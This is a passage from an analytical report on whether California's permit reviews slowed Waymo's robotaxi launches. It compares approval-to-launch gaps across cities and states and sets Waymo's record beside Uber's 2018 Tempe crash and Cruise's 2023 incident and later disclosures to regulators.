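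Waymo accounted for 14 of the 198 days, and comment periods and staff review took up the rest. The public got better information about teenagers and power cuts as a result, but staff had no authority to make a second assessment of the driving.

### When Waymo used its permission

The approval took effect on August 14, the day staff signed it. Waymo again said it would expand gradually, as it had in January when it told the CPUC about "technology validation and incremental expansion". The next table lists the launches that followed alongside earlier ones.

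| Step | Approval | Launch | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides for staff in San Francisco | DMV testing permit, Oct. 2018 | March 2022 | Up to 41 months |
| Paid driverless rides in San Francisco | CPUC, Aug. 10, 2023 | Driverless rides already running | None for the driving |
| First public riders in Los Angeles | CPUC, March 1, 2024 | March 14, 2024 | 13 days |
| Palo Alto and Mountain View | CPUC, March 1, 2024 | March 2025 | About a year |
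| San José | CPUC, May 19, 2025 | Nov. 2025 | About six months |
| Ojai for all riders in San Francisco and Los Angeles | CPUC, Aug. 14, 2026 | Aug. 19, 2026 | 5 days |
| First public riders in San Diego | CPUC, Aug. 14, 2026 | Sept. 1, 2026 | 18 days |
| San Diego for everyone | CPUC, Aug. 14, 2026 | Oct. 14, 2026 | 61 days |
| Sacramento | CPUC, Aug. 14, 2026 | Not among the expansions of Nov. 3 | At least 81 days |
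| East Bay | CPUC, Aug. 14, 2026 | Not among the expansions of Nov. 3 | At least 81 days |

Waymo often used the same approval quickly in one place and slowly in another. The letter of March 1, 2024, covered both Los Angeles, where service opened two weeks later, and Mountain View, where it opened after a year. Waymo had tested around Mountain View for longer than almost anywhere, so unfamiliar streets are a poor explanation for the delay. It may have preferred to send its cars to a bigger market. The CPUC did not cause the delay, since it had already given its approval, but the delay is weak evidence that Waymo held back for safety.

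Long gaps between approval and launch also follow from the way Waymo applies. A company that expects a review to take months has good reason to include every place it might want to operate in one application. Even a reckless company could not have opened 18 counties in a week, so the wait in Napa or Sonoma is weak evidence that Waymo is cautious. San Diego and Sacramento are more useful cases because Waymo had announced plans for both and already had cars there.

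Waymo opened service in San Diego first. About a week after the approval, Aere reported in *Like it or not, Waymo is ready to fully launch* (2026) that the company had a couple of dozen vehicles in the city. On September 1, Waymo began inviting members of the public in batches to ride within an area of about 50 square miles, according to KGTV's *Waymo welcomes first San Diego riders starting Tuesday* (2026). Six weeks later, anyone with the app could hail a car there, the company announced in *From the road* (2026). On November 3, Waymo extended the service north to La Jolla.

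Waymo started on much the same scale in Denver, where the CPUC has no authority. *Waymo has arrived in Denver* (KUNC, 2026) reports that service there began in the same month, covering about 60 square miles but not the airport, and that Waymo promised to expand gradually. Starting with a small area is evidently Waymo's own habit, and California's approval process is not needed to explain it.

However, Waymo now opens its service to everyone much sooner. San Francisco's waiting list lasted ten months after the 2023 vote. The public waited about eight months after the first invitations in Los Angeles, and only six weeks in San Diego. All three cities were under the same CPUC program, so the shorter waits more likely resulted from changes at Waymo, such as better technology, more cars or greater confidence.

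### Sacramento and the East Bay

The permit did not hold Waymo back in Sacramento. The company announced its expansion to the city on February 5, 2026, 76 days after the DMV had allowed driverless operation there. Human drivers were then taking the first cars to Sacramento, CBS News reported in *Waymo officially announces expansion into Sacramento*. In late July, CBS News' *Sacramento Waymo rollout expected next month as city prepares for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a launch was expected in August. But when the CPUC's approval arrived, Waymo still had technicians in its Sacramento cars, according to KALW's *Waymo expanding to Sacramento, San Diego* (2026), and the company said it was still validating its technology there.

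Waymo did not need the CPUC's approval to remove those technicians. Its staff had ridden without a safety driver in San Francisco eight months before the CPUC issued the driverless pilot permit, and the DMV had cleared Sacramento for driverless cars in November 2025. By mid-August 2026, Waymo had gone almost nine months without using the DMV's permission in Sacramento. Waymo may have waited out of caution or because its cars were not ready.

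The East Bay is a similar case with less evidence. The approval covered Alameda and Contra Costa counties, and Moura thought in August that service might arrive within months and very probably within a year. Waymo's next Bay Area expansion, on November 3, was in the South Bay instead. It added places including the Berryessa transit station in San José and more of Los Gatos, and brought the Bay Area service to 350 square miles, according to KALW's *Waymo expands service in South Bay* (2026). A spokesperson said the company had not yet identified exactly where it would expand next. This suggests that Waymo was choosing among places it was already allowed to serve rather than waiting for permission.

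### How much the review delayed San Diego

San Diego is harder to judge because it opened so soon after the approval. The earlier formula assumed that a company could launch on the day permission arrived, but in practice it needs some time to invite riders and prepare cars. If that takes *s* days, the launch date becomes

*L* = max(*P* + *s*, *R*)

where *P* is still the date of the last approval and *R* the date on which the company would have launched without a gate. San Diego's gap was 18 days. Waymo had needed 13 in Los Angeles, so most or all of those 18 days could have been preparation. The gap is too short to rule out that Waymo had been waiting for the CPUC.

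The CPUC delayed Waymo's public opening in San Diego by at most about 55 days. That figure assumes Waymo could have opened on July 8, the day it announced the service. The real delay was probably shorter, because Waymo was then still testing there with safety drivers and had not yet given its employees driverless rides, which it normally does before opening to the public. Waymo also took just as long to open Denver and Tampa, which were in the same July announcement.

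If staff had taken 54 days to complete the review, as they did in 2025, approval would have come on March 23. Waymo's San Diego cars still had safety drivers more than three months after that date, although the DMV had allowed driverless operation since November. A March approval would therefore have let Waymo charge for driverless rides that it was not yet giving.

This argument is weaker because Waymo knew the application was pending. Managers may have put off work in San Diego after the suspension in February, which would make 55 days too low an upper limit. But the two previous reviews had each taken less than two months, so when Waymo filed in January it could reasonably have hoped for an answer by spring. If it had been eager to launch then, it would probably have been further along with driverless testing. The most likely effect on San Diego is a delay of a few weeks or none.

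The Ojai is better evidence of a longer delay. Waymo launched the van in May 2026, beginning in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix, but could not use it for paid driverless rides in California until August 14. It opened the Ojai to all riders five days later, as Washenko (2026) reported in *Waymo Ojai vans are now available for all riders in three cities*. Such a quick launch suggests that the vans had already been ready, perhaps for as long as three months.

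Phoenix complicates that explanation, because Waymo needed no CPUC approval there. Yet it also opened the Ojai to Phoenix riders in general only on August 19. Either Waymo was not ready to offer the van to everyone until August, in which case California's review delayed it little, or it held back the Phoenix launch so that all three cities could open together.

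## Arizona and other states that required little permission

Waymo needed no approval comparable to the CPUC's when it began carrying passengers around Phoenix in 2017. It still took almost three years to go from its first tests there with nobody at the wheel to a driverless service for the general public. If permits had been the main constraint, Waymo should have moved much faster in Arizona than in California.

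### Arizona's rules

Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, courted technology companies that disliked California's rules. *How Arizona became a driverless car utopia*, a November 2017 New York Times report, describes him approaching Eric Schmidt, then Alphabet's chairman, with a business card and talking points in early 2016. Soon afterwards, Waymo began looking at Chandler, a suburb of Phoenix. Local officials promised not to interfere, and Waymo started operations there in August 2016.

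Ducey had signed an executive order on automated vehicles a year earlier. The law firm Snell & Wilmer quotes the order's four rules for pilot programs. Operators had to be authorized by the developer, hold a driver's license, and be able to direct the car if it needed help. The owner had to show proof of financial responsibility, in practice insurance. Companies did not have to apply for anything. When Uber moved its test cars to the state in December 2016, the Arizona Department of Transportation boasted in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that there were "no special permits or licensing required".

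It was unclear whether these rules allowed a car with nobody inside. State officials told the New York Times that a licensed driver had to be somewhere in the vehicle, which would allow an employee in the back seat but not an empty car. Waymo had already been testing without anyone behind the wheel since mid-October 2017, according to the Colorado Department of Transportation's *Waymo First to Put Self-Driving Cars on U.S. Roads*. Arizona did not stop the tests, and the committee Ducey had set up to oversee self-driving cars had met only once or twice.

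On March 1, 2018, Ducey issued a second order that explicitly covered cars without drivers. Phoenix New Times' *New Rules* reported that companies already running them had 60 days to comply. A company had to state in writing that its vehicles met federal standards or had an exemption, could obey traffic law, and would come to a safe stop if the automated system failed. The vehicles also had to be registered and insured. If a company did not send the statement, the state could order its vehicles off the roads.

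In 2021 the legislature wrote much of the order into law. A company must now also give the state a plan for dealing with the police, according to the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating WITHOUT Driver*. The company files both documents but does not have to wait for an answer, as it would for a California permit. No one at the state examines the software. Kevin Biesty, a deputy director at the transportation department, said "a lot of it is self-certification" in Fronteras Desk's *Waymo's Driverless Taxi Service Debuts In Arizona, Promises Slow Rollout*.

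Charging fares in Arizona did require a permit, the same one Uber and Lyft held as ride-hailing companies. Waymo applied for it on January 12, 2018, and received it on January 24, according to Roads & Bridges' *Waymo to launch ride-hailing service with autonomous vehicles* (2018). California took 241 days to make the equivalent decision in 2023.

### What Waymo did in Phoenix

Waymo used this freedom slowly. The table shows who could ride at each stage and how often there was a person at the wheel.

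| Date | Who could ride | Human at the wheel |
|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | Selected "early riders", for free | Always |
| October 2017 | Nobody from the public | None in some test cars |
| December 2018 | About 400 early riders, for a fare | On nearly all rides |
| Early 2020 | About 1,500 customers | On 90 to 95 percent of rides |
| October 2020 | Existing customers, then anyone with the app | None at first |

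Waymo launched its commercial service, Waymo One, in December 2018, more than ten months after it received the ride-hailing permit. The main changes were the fare and the end of the non-disclosure agreements that early riders had signed. In its announcement, Waymo (2018) wrote that trained drivers would supervise the cars at first because it was "proceeding carefully with the comfort and convenience of our riders in mind".

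Accounts differ on when passengers began riding without a driver. Fortune (2018) reported in March that early riders could now do so. Bloomberg News' *Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (2020) dates the driverless service for a few hundred early riders to the summer of 2019. Waymo's post of December 2018 mentions driverless rides for some early riders, so there were probably a few such rides in 2018 and a regular service from 2019.

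Waymo was still giving few driverless rides in Arizona by early 2020, more than two years after the first tests. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* puts the company's total in the state at 1,000 to 2,000 rides a week, so the 5 to 10 percent that were driverless amounted to 50 to 200 a week.

Through September 2020, Waymo had driven more than 20 million self-driving miles, but only 74,000 of them, about 0.4 percent, were driverless. This comparison somewhat exaggerates the company's reluctance, because the 20 million miles go back to 2009, when driverless operation was not yet possible. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall et al., 2020) allows a fairer comparison by giving separate figures for the roads around Phoenix where Waymo was running driverless cars. On those roads, Waymo drove 6.1 million miles with trained operators in 2019 alone. It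 drove 65,000 miles without them between January 2019 and September 2020, or about 100 miles a day for the whole fleet.

Those 65,000 miles leave about 9,000 of the 74,000 total for everything before 2019 and everywhere outside Phoenix. Fortune had written of dozens of empty minivans on the streets in November 2017, but they can't have driven far. Krafcik, who was still chief executive, told reporters in 2020 that it had taken two years to get three cars running at the same time without drivers, and another year to get a hundred.

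Waymo opened the driverless service to the public on October 8, 2020. Bloomberg reported that the service area shrank from about 100 square miles to about 50. The cars kept to roads with speed limits of 45 miles an hour or less and did not run driverless in heavy rain or dust storms. Waymo (2020) planned to bring back trained drivers later in the year to cover a larger area. It could have served the larger area with safety drivers all along, so the smaller area was probably where it trusted the cars to drive alone.

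### Why permits do not explain the delay

The latest plausible date for the last permission Waymo needed from Arizona is May 14, 2018, when the state's public safety department issued its protocol for police dealing with driverless cars. By then Waymo had been running such cars for seven months and already had its permit to charge fares. The public launch came nearly 29 months after the protocol, so Arizona's requirements did not hold it back.

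California's rules might still have affected where Waymo worked. *Waymo's Arizona rollout is a black eye for the Golden State*, from the R Street Institute, makes this case. R Street, a think tank that favors free markets, complains that California treated driverless cars as forbidden until officials wrote rules to allow them. The legislature had passed a law on automated vehicles in 2012, with regulations due by the start of 2015, but the DMV was still finishing the rules for driverless cars when Waymo's empty minivans appeared in Chandler. Waymo could not legally have run the same test outside its own offices in California.

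R Street is right that rules influenced where Waymo went. The company got its first driverless testing permit in California in October 2018, a year after it had started in Arizona, and the governor's courtship is another sign of the rules' influence. Phoenix had other attractions too. David King, who studies transportation at Arizona State University, told Fronteras Desk that the city was an ideal test because its builders had made it easy to drive in, and that the state's "light regulatory touch" also helped. Phoenix is also dry and warm.

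But R Street's argument makes the later slowness harder to blame on regulation, because a company that moves to another state to escape a barrier should speed up once it arrives, unless something else is in the way. Working far from headquarters could have slowed the engineers, in which case California's rules would have caused some of the delay in Phoenix. Nobody at Waymo seems to have offered this explanation, though, and it would have to account for a delay of years rather than months.

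### Missed targets and unbuilt cars

Waymo planned to expand faster than it did. Autoblog (2021) spoke to a former employee who had been told on joining in 2017 that driverless fleets would reach nine cities within 18 months. Staff talked of having solved 99 percent of the problem. "We all assumed it was ready," another said. In March 2018 the New York Times reported that Krafcik intended to launch a driverless service for the public by the end of the year because he was confident the cars could handle virtually any situation.

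The company also arranged to buy so many cars that it must have expected to grow fast. In 2018 it announced plans for up to 62,000 Chrysler minivans and up to 20,000 Jaguars. At the time of the November 2026 recall, its driverless fleet had 4,488 vehicles, about 5 percent of the 82,000 planned.

When Waymo One opened with drivers in December 2018, Phoenix New Times' *Drivers Needed* (2018) pointed out that Krafcik had missed his target. In explaining why, on condition that it not be quoted directly, Waymo played down safety and emphasized comfort. Its cars could take too long to merge when other drivers were assertive, slowed unnecessarily when unsure about something on the sidewalk, and sometimes dropped people off in awkward places. Waymo also told the newspaper that a fully driverless ride-hailing service was still a long way off.

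Other reporting from that year makes the problems sound worse. The Information's *Waymo's Big Ambitions Slowed by Tech Trouble* (2018) found that the minivans struggled to cross the T-intersection nearest the company's base in Chandler. A woman who worked nearby said she had almost hit one when it stopped abruptly in the middle of a turn. Jalopnik's *Google's Self-Driving Cars Have Trouble With Basic Driving Tasks* summarized the rest of the investigation, which drew on five unnamed people with direct knowledge of the program and found that the vans had trouble turning left across oncoming traffic, merging on highways and responding correctly to the lights that control how fast cars join a freeway. Waymo answered that such left turns are inherently dangerous and that UPS tells its drivers to avoid them. That may be true, but a taxi that can't reliably turn left isn't ready to operate without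 a human driver.

By 2021 Waymo had been running a public driverless service for months, but its cars still sometimes got stuck. In May a YouTuber named Joel Johnson filmed his Waymo stopping in front of a row of traffic cones. It blocked a busy road for most of 14 minutes, then drove away from the technician sent to help. Claims Journal's *Robotaxi Race Opens Up as Top Contender Waymo in Low Gear*, from December 2021, lists freight pallets, a misplaced stop sign and road-paving equipment among the obstacles that had left cars needing help from staff. One regular customer reported waiting up to 30 minutes for a ride.

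Waymo also had problems with its vehicles. Former staff told Autoblog that engineers had to take each car apart and rebuild it by hand, and that one misplaced wire could delay them by days. People familiar with the carmakers' plans said Waymo had sharply cut its orders of minivan parts and taken far fewer Jaguars than expected. Waymo denied that it was short of vehicles or behind on its internal targets, and called the agreements "fluid and subject to change". Both accounts could be true if the company lowered its targets. But a shortage of cars cannot explain the slow rollout during the first years in Phoenix, when Waymo had hundreds of minivans and put a person at the wheel of nearly all of them.

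Based on these reports, unready technology explains Waymo's missed 2018 target better than permit requirements do. The reports come largely from anonymous former employees, some of whom left frustrated, and from neighbors who were stuck behind the cars, but Waymo conceded much of their substance in its explanation to Phoenix New Times. The vehicle plans are the strongest evidence, because executives do not usually plan for 82,000 cars while intending to expand cautiously. At least some of what Waymo later called gradualism therefore resulted from the failure of a faster plan.

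This doesn't settle whether the company was also cautious. Most of the faults made the cars annoying or liable to get stuck, and a less careful company might have tolerated them. The crash record was fairly good. Schwall and colleagues counted 47 contacts with other vehicles or people, 29 of them only in counterfactual simulations, over 6.1 million miles with operators and 65,000 without. They expected none of the 47 to cause severe or life-threatening injuries, and nearly all involved a mistake by somebody else. Those are Waymo's figures, and the miles are too few to show how often deaths would occur. Still, the figures suggest that by the end of 2019 Waymo had a car that rarely hit anything and chose to keep an operator in it for more than nine rides in ten.

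Waymo also launched before it had fixed every fault. The car that got stuck at the cones was part of a service that the company had judged ready seven months earlier. The decision to launch in October 2020 rather than the previous year was therefore partly a judgment about which faults were acceptable.

### The Uber crash

In March 2018, an Uber test car with an inattentive safety driver killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Tempe, next to Chandler. Brad Templeton, who worked on Google's self-driving team in its early years, thinks this is why Waymo missed its target. In *Waymo soft launches in Phoenix, but...* (2018), he argued that the death had used up the public's normal tolerance for mistakes. In his view, Waymo could not risk a mistake in Phoenix so soon afterwards, especially one that people could blame on haste or on removing the safety driver. Even an accident that injured nobody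 would be a problem if it could have injured someone.

Templeton, who describes himself as a great supporter of Waymo, also guessed that the company had seriously discussed leaving Phoenix. He thought the benefit of moving would have been limited because the crash had slowed everyone down everywhere.

Former employees' accounts give some support for this. Several told Autoblog that Alphabet was extremely cautious, particularly after the crash. They also said Waymo's board turned down Krafcik's proposal to show off the cars in several cities in 2018. The board said it was worried about repeating the mistake of Google Glass, the computerized glasses that Google had released too early, which suggests that Alphabet had its own reasons to avoid a premature launch.

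The timing does not perfectly fit the theory that the Uber crash made driverless service too risky. The New York Times published Krafcik's confident forecast on March 27, nine days after Herzberg died, so if the theory is right, the company either hadn't yet realized the risk or didn't want to admit it. The trouble at the intersection in Chandler would also have existed regardless of what Uber did. In August, Robohub's *Waymo's left turns frustrate other drivers* (2018) noted that Waymo still very rarely ran without a safety driver, and only on limited streets.

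The crash probably raised the standard that Waymo's cars had to meet when they were already falling short of it. In Phoenix in 2018, a car hesitating in an intersection, ordinarily a nuisance, might have ended the program. Some of that risk was regulatory. Arizona required little before a launch, but Ducey's suspension of Uber's testing after the crash showed Waymo that the governor could shut a company down afterwards. Missy Cummings, who then directed a laboratory on humans and automation at Duke University, thought Arizona had far too few rules but praised Waymo for its caution.

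### Whether California was watching

Waymo may also have been careful in Arizona because it wanted permission in California, where opponents of its applications could have cited a serious crash in Chandler. Waymo had its headquarters in California and had to send the state an annual report on how often its safety drivers took over, which Arizona did not require. When Krafcik opened the Phoenix service in 2020, he told reporters that Waymo would love to bring it to "our home state of California".

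California's DMV granted Waymo a driverless testing permit in October 2018, but two months later the company still opened its Phoenix service with safety drivers in nearly every car. This suggests that wanting California's approval was not an important reason for Waymo's caution, though it is not conclusive, because the more valuable deployment permits were still years away. Wanting that approval also gave Waymo a reason to hurry, since the best evidence it could show the DMV was a long record of driverless miles, and by September 2020 it had only 74,000.

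California's regulation could plausibly explain some of Waymo's caution in Phoenix, even though Arizona had few rules. For now this is a guess, because no document or former employee in the reporting from those years connects a decision in Phoenix to an application in Sacramento.

Waymo was also slow to ask for permission it would have needed in Arizona. It inquired in 2018 about picking up passengers at Phoenix's airport but did not pursue the permit, according to government records cited by Claims Journal. The airport therefore could not have been holding up an application. Waymo (2022) announced public driverless rides between the airport and downtown in December 2022, more than two years after the suburban service opened.

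### Launches in other states

One company's record in one metropolitan area is weak evidence, and the technology of 2018 has little bearing on the decisions Waymo makes now. Since then, Waymo has opened in several other states that let companies run driverless cars without anything like the approvals California's two agencies require. The next table compares some of those launches with two in California. The first date is when Waymo announced that it would bring its service to the city, usually long before it gives an exact start date.

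| City | Announced | Driverless service for the public | Months |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Los Angeles, California | Oct. 2022 | Nov. 2024, open to everyone | 25 |
| Austin, Texas | Aug. 2023 | March 2025, through Uber's app | 19 |
| Atlanta, Georgia | Sept. 2024 | June 2025, through Uber's app | 9 |
| Miami, Florida | Dec. 2024 | Jan. 2026, by invitation | 13 |
| San Diego, California | Nov. 2025 | Sept. 2026, by invitation | 10 |
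| Tampa, Florida | Nov. 2025 | Sept. 2026 | 10 |

Los Angeles took the longest, at 25 months, but eight of those months came after the CPUC's approval, while Waymo kept its waiting list. Without the list, the wait would have been 17 months, two fewer than in Austin. More recently, San Diego and Tampa each took ten months, although only San Diego needed the CPUC's approval.

Atlanta was quickest, probably in part because Uber already had customers there and helped run the fleet. Miami, where Waymo used its own app, took four months longer under a similarly permissive law. Waymo also expected a wait in Tennessee, announcing in September 2025 that it planned to open in Nashville with Lyft the following year.

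Announcement dates are an imperfect starting point because companies choose them. Waymo might announce a California city later in its preparations than a Texas one because it expects a slow review, which would make the wait look shorter than it was. Six cities are too few to measure a modest effect, but they are enough to rule out a large one. If California's approvals were adding a year to each launch, San Diego could hardly have kept pace with Tampa. A fast launch also does not prove that the car was ready, since Waymo's vehicles in both Austin and Atlanta later passed stopped school buses illegally.

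Texas has since moved somewhat closer to California's approach. Under a 2017 law, a company could run driverless cars there if they were insured and registered, recorded crash data and could obey traffic law. Cities could not add their own rules. Senate Bill 2807, which the state passed in 2025, requires a company to get authorization from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles before it carries passengers or freight commercially without a driver. The company must certify much the same things as in Arizona and supply a plan for police and firefighters. The department can restrict, suspend or revoke the authorization if it finds that the cars endanger the public.

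Texas's requirement took effect in May 2026, more than a year after Waymo opened in Austin, so it can't have slowed that launch. It adds a condition for operating where there was none, though the state relies mostly on the company's own word that the condition is met. The larger change for Waymo is that Texas officials now have a specific procedure for taking its cars off the road. Waymo therefore has more to lose from a mistake in a state where it once needed almost no permission to start.

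## Uber, Cruise and Tesla under similar rules

Waymo moved slowly even in states with few requirements, but its record alone can't show whether another developer would have done the same. Several other companies operated under the same state laws. If those laws determined the pace of rollout, the companies should have taken similar steps at similar times, with similar safeguards. Large differences would have to come from something else, such as their technology, owners or managers' willingness to take risks.

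Uber tested its cars a few miles from Waymo's in the Phoenix suburbs. Cruise needed the same permits as Waymo to carry passengers in San Francisco. Tesla has run ride services under strict rules in California and loose rules in Texas, so its conduct in the two states can be compared.

### Uber in Arizona

Uber began testing self-driving cars in San Francisco in December 2016 without the DMV's testing permit, which Google already held. It argued that it needed no permit because an employee monitored each car. The DMV disagreed and, within about a week, cancelled the registrations of all Uber's self-driving vehicles. DeArman's *The Wild, Wild West* recounts that one of them had run a red light. Uber moved its cars to Arizona, whose governor welcomed it, saying "California may not want you, but we do".

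The permit mainly required trained drivers and insurance, so it would not have been a heavy burden. Two companies facing the same requirement had already responded differently.

In the fall of 2017, Waymo and Uber both began taking people out of their cars around Phoenix. Waymo removed the driver from a few minivans to test whether they could operate without one. Uber had been putting two employees in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events on a laptop. It gave both jobs to the person at the wheel, which it said allowed it to run more test vehicles. Uber's change looked less bold than Waymo's, but it made the job harder for a person the car still depended on.

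On the night of March 18, 2018, an Uber car was driving itself through Tempe at 45 miles an hour when Elaine Herzberg began walking her bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 350 feet away. The software never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, and Uber had not programmed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The operator, distracted by her phone, looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour.

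Uber had also switched off the Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while its own system was driving. Uber's software did not brake hard once it judged a crash unavoidable, even though braking could have reduced the force of the impact. This left the operator as the remaining safeguard, and the NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid Herzberg or lessen the impact if she had been watching.

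Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. Cameras filmed the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage unless someone had reported a problem. They still caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones between April 2017 and February 2018, and fired nine of them, so Uber had evidence of the danger before the crash. Google had also published its own account of inattentive drivers in October 2015, two years before Uber removed the second employee. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber’s 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) quotes the NTSB's chair, Robert Sumwalt, calling the crash "the last link in a long chain" of decisions.

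Uber may also have been less willing than Waymo to accept an uncomfortable ride. DeArman relays press reports that Uber had tuned its software to ignore harmless objects, such as plastic bags, because constant braking would give passengers a rough ride. Uber's first investigation blamed this tuning for Herzberg's death, while the NTSB put more weight on the software's failure to recognize her. Passengers in Waymo's and Cruise's cars complained that the cars braked suddenly when nothing was there.

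Nearly all of Waymo's passengers in Phoenix at the time also rode with a safety driver, who could have lost concentration too. The NTSB examined Uber because someone had died, but nobody has published a comparable investigation of how well Waymo supervised its drivers, so the comparison is incomplete. The evidence does show that Arizona's rules allowed very different levels of care.

Uber's behavior also changed while the rules stayed much the same. It stopped testing on all public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor ordered it to stop there. When it resumed in December 2018, it drove only on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour and with two employees in each car. By then it had also created a safety department and turned Volvo's emergency braking back on. According to Uber's own simulation, its September 2018 software would have started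 braking more than four seconds before the impact and avoided Herzberg. Uber made these improvements within nine months, so it could probably have made many of them before the crash.

California's permit requirement quickly stopped Uber in that state, but the company moved its cars, and the risk, to Arizona. The requirement might not have prevented the crash even if Uber had stayed. Uber later applied for the permit and received it in March 2017. The permit required trained drivers, and the NTSB found that the operator in the crash was trained and understood the system.

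The NTSB listed Arizona's weak oversight among the factors that contributed to the crash. It recommended that NHTSA require companies to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads and review whether the safeguards were adequate, as ISHN reported. Such a review could have found the missing safety department and the disabled brakes, which an agency that checked only licenses and insurance would have had no reason to look for.

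### Cruise in San Francisco

Cruise is a closer comparison because it needed permits from the same two agencies as Waymo to run the same kind of service in the same city. It started in San Francisco in 2013, and General Motors (GM) bought it in 2016. The DMV issued deployment permits to Cruise and Waymo on September 30, 2021, but Cruise's permit covered cars with no driver, while Waymo's covered cars with a safety driver.

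Much of what is public about Cruise comes from a report that Cruise and GM commissioned from the law firm Quinn Emanuel, and that Cruise filed with the CPUC (Cruise, 2024). The table combines dates from the report with dates from the agencies.

| Step in San Francisco | Cruise | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless rides begin | Sept. 2021 | March 2022, for staff |
| Applies to charge for them | Nov. 2021 | Dec. 2022 |
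| Receives permission | June 2022 | Aug. 2023 |

Cruise gained the right to charge 14 months before Waymo did. A permit date depends on when the company applies and how long the agency takes:

*P* = *A* + *D*

Waymo received permission about 14 months after Cruise. About 13 months of that gap came from Waymo applying later. The remaining month came from its longer review, which took about eight months, compared with about seven for Cruise.

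Waymo may not have waited out of caution. It already had a driverless service in Phoenix, while Cruise had only San Francisco until it got its Phoenix permits in September 2022, so Waymo may have had less need to hurry. Its cars may also have needed more time before they could handle the city. But if the permit process had determined the timing, the two companies would have reached this stage much closer together.

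The companies' statements about safety would not have shown which one was more careful. In its annual report for 2022, GM promised that safety would be "the gating metric" for Cruise's expansion, but also said the goal was to deliver the service "as soon as possible". Waymo describes its own launches in very similar terms, which is a good reason to give more weight to a company's actions than to its published principles.

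In the August 2023 vote, the CPUC also allowed Cruise to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. About a week later, after a Cruise car and a fire truck collided, the DMV asked the company to halve its active fleet, and Cruise agreed.

On October 2, a Nissan with a human driver hit a woman crossing a downtown street against the signal. The impact threw her in front of a Cruise car, which braked but ran into her. The software misread this as a collision from the side. The car tried to pull over instead of staying put, and it dragged her about 20 feet. The software allowed the car to travel up to 100 feet. According to the software engineer Dan Luu, who published notes on the Quinn Emanuel report, the car stopped early because one wheel was spinning against the woman's leg and the system took this for a faulty sensor.

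The crash happened at 9:29 p.m., half an hour before Cruise's paid service could start each night under the CPUC's original limits. Extending the hours probably put more cars in busier traffic, but it did not cause the software fault, which a car operating after 10 p.m. would also have had.

### What Cruise's managers did next

On the afternoon of October 3, Cruise's safety and engineering teams asked whether the company should ground its fleet until they had a fix. Chief executive Kyle Vogt and chief operating officer Gil West decided that the evidence did not justify it, given the cars' overall record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case", meaning an extremely rare event. He had some grounds for this, since it was the first crash in more than five million miles in which a Cruise car had injured a pedestrian. But a car that does not detect a person underneath it is dangerous,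 even if that rarely happens.

Waymo says its staff can restrict its fleet at any hour, and Cruise's staff could evidently raise the possibility of restricting theirs with the company's leaders. Such an internal procedure restrains a company only if its leaders are willing to accept the consequences of using it.

Quinn Emanuel's lawyers reviewed more than 205,000 documents and interviewed 88 current or former employees and contractors. They found that Cruise's leaders, who were trying to expand in San Francisco at the time, were preoccupied with news stories that blamed their car for the whole accident. In internal messages that night, one executive wrote that the company was "under siege" and that "we are drowning". By the next morning, more than 100 employees knew that the car had dragged the woman, but senior managers decided not to correct the public statement, which omitted this. Staff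 kept telling reporters that the car had stopped immediately after hitting her.

Cruise employees then met NHTSA, the DMV and the mayor's office but did not mention the dragging aloud. They planned to play a 45-second video that showed it and answer any questions. But the engineer presenting the video had a poor internet connection at home, so the officials may not have seen the dragging. That afternoon, the same video played properly for San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the dragging and asked about it.

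Cruise gave NHTSA the full video later that day but did not give it to the DMV until October 13 or the CPUC until October 19. Cruise's first two written reports to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. The DMV, which said it had learned of the car's second movement from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Cruise then stopped its driverless cars in every other market and recalled 950 driving systems.

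Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but it did not find that employees had set out to mislead regulators. That conclusion should be treated with some caution because the firm was working for Cruise and GM and did not interview the regulators. But in November 2024, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California announced in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that Cruise had accepted responsibility for giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. Cruise agreed to pay $500,000.

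The review is good evidence that Cruise was under pressure to protect its reputation after the crash. It is weaker evidence that similar pressure had led Cruise to launch too soon, because Quinn Emanuel did not examine whether the cars or the company's safety processes were adequate. Luu thinks the secrecy the lawyers condemned is normal in technology companies, and that Cruise was probably more open than most large ones would have been.

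California's permit system restrained Cruise more effectively after the crash than before it. Early limits on hours, speed and fleet size kept the first paid service small, but the agencies removed most of them before anyone discovered the fault. The DMV's suspension of Cruise's permits was effective but came three weeks after the crash, partly because the DMV depended on Cruise for the evidence.

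The suspension also hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Fortune (2024) reported that Cruise faced a possible $1.5 million penalty over the alleged coverup and had offered to pay $75,000. Neither amount would have much effect on a company owned by GM. After the suspension, Cruise shelved its expansion plans and cut 24 percent of its staff, and in December 2024 GM stopped funding its robotaxi business.

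Any rival could learn from what happened to Cruise in October 2023, but fear of the same fate can have influenced only Waymo's decisions from then on. By that time, Waymo had spent years moving slowly in Phoenix and had applied to charge fares in San Francisco long after Cruise did.

### Tesla in California and Texas

Tesla sells cars with a driver-assistance system, now called Full Self-Driving (Supervised), that steers and brakes while the owner watches the road. Google dropped its version of such a system after watching its volunteers stop paying attention, while Tesla put its own on sale and kept improving it. Neither company needed a permit like California's to sell such a system, so each was free to choose.

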